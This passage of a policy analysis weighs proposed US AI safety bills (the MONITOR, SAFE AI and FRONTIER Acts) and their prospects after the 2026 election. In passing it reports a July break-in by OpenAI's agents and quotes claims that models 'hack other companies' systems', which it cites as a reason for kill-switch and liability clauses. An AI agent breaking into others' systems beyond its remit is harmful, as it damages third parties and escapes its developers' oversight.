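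| Who tests the models | Nobody | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Liability | Nothing new | Not among the main provisions | Not among the main provisions | Developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law, so the requirement is less radical than it sounds. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strictest of the three. It would let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight", which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It is also the only one with a Republican sponsor.

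### Which clauses came from the backlash

The clause on state laws has the clearest connection to public and political hostility. Republican governors and conservative broadcasters helped to defeat preemption of state AI laws in 2025, and unions and consumer groups attacked the June 2026 draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that as late as mid-September senators were working on a draft that would have overridden state AI laws. By December, none of the three main proposals overrode stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

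Part of the change comes from the bills having different sponsors. Obernolte, who has worked for preemption since 2025, is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says they are still talking. After the election, Democrats no longer needed to agree to preempt state laws to get a bill through a Republican House. But Maloy, the one Republican involved, also praised the SAFE AI Act for leaving room "for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own".

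The power to block a model can't have come from the election, because the September draft already contained it. Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. That bill would also let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

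The sponsors of the newer bills also talk about such events. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "hack other companies' systems", and Beyer mentions "recent AI incidents" and experts' warnings. Schiff gave similar reasons in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), and added that Congress had already failed to regulate social media. The dates support the sponsors' account, but politicians prefer to cite dangers rather than polls, so their statements don't rule out public pressure.

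The liability clause probably reflects both the July break-in and anger at AI companies. The break-in is a clear example of an unintended action against a third party. Democrats were also looking for ways to let people sue AI companies, and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* described a House draft with that aim. Anger at the companies makes such a clause easier to defend.

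The limits on the pace of development are closest to what safety advocates had been asking for. AI company employees called for something similar in their July letter. A bill with a Republican sponsor included these limits despite two months of attacks on effective altruism.

The bills also don't look like regulatory capture by Anthropic. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers, and safety advocates widely criticised it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and wrote that it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. The three proposals that followed went in the opposite direction from Anthropic's draft.

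All three concern the most advanced models. None is mainly about data centres, electricity bills or jobs, the issues that had angered voters most. Public anger gave Democrats the power to pass an AI law, but it did not determine the law's contents.

### What stands in the way

The present Congress has only about a month left. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Three other AI bills, in the Senate, had no timetable for a vote, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). The sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, under Democratic leaders.

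With 55 or 56 senators, Democrats will need four or five Republican votes to end a filibuster. Hashim expects these votes to be easier to get than before, because a heavy defeat makes Republicans more willing to oppose Trump and because the industry's super PACs now look less frightening. He predicts a bill tougher than the original FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027.

Trump would still have to sign it, or two thirds of both chambers would have to override his veto. By WilmerHale's figures, an override would need about 34 House Republicans and a dozen Republican senators. Hashim thinks Trump might sign, since he hates losing and the companies have begun to soften their opposition. But Trump could justify a veto by saying that the companies have already promised to hire auditors under the White House Accord.

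Democrats might also make the necessary Republican votes harder to get. At a party conference in Denver in November, the strategist Rob Flaherty said that neither party had owned the AI issue at the start of the campaign and that Democrats now had the lead, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). Flaherty helped found Tomorrow Together, which spent $6.5 million on candidates who wanted more regulation. His strategy makes sense for winning elections, but if voters come to see AI rules as a Democratic cause, Republicans may oppose them for that reason alone, as they did with climate policy. Public First's effort to win support in both parties has also suffered, because most of its Republican candidates in close races lost.

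Some Republicans are resisting that division. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, has distanced himself from Trump's position, and Moran argues that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let American companies move fast.

Democrats also disagree among themselves. Irwin and colleagues point out that the new majority includes many kinds of Democrats with little consensus on AI. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) argues that the party can't wait until 2028 to deliver. But Trahan's bill has no binding federal safety standards, while Schiff wants to require approval for every advanced model. The party must therefore first decide how strict to be.

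Holding hearings will be easier than passing a law. WilmerHale expects Democrats to use subpoenas to examine chip exports, military uses of AI, companies' safety testing and their financial ties to the administration, including donations to the White House ballroom. It advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to keep them consistent with what they tell Congress. AI safety donors will probably face scrutiny too. WilmerHale's *2026 US Midterm Elections and the Impact on Philanthropy and Nonprofits* (2026) predicts that both parties will keep examining nonprofits' foreign funding and links to China.

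One scandal is already under way. In the first week of December, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang about chips that had allegedly reached China through a customer. Huang said he had not known about this. Culpepper and Lee's theory requires that bills be ready, and this time they are. But these bills are about testing models, and lawmakers may prefer to tighten export controls.

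If the SAFE AI Act became law, the commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a dangerous model, but most of the other measures would start only 18 months later. Even if Trump signed it as early as March 2027, most of the duties it places on developers would begin in September 2028, two months before the next presidential election.
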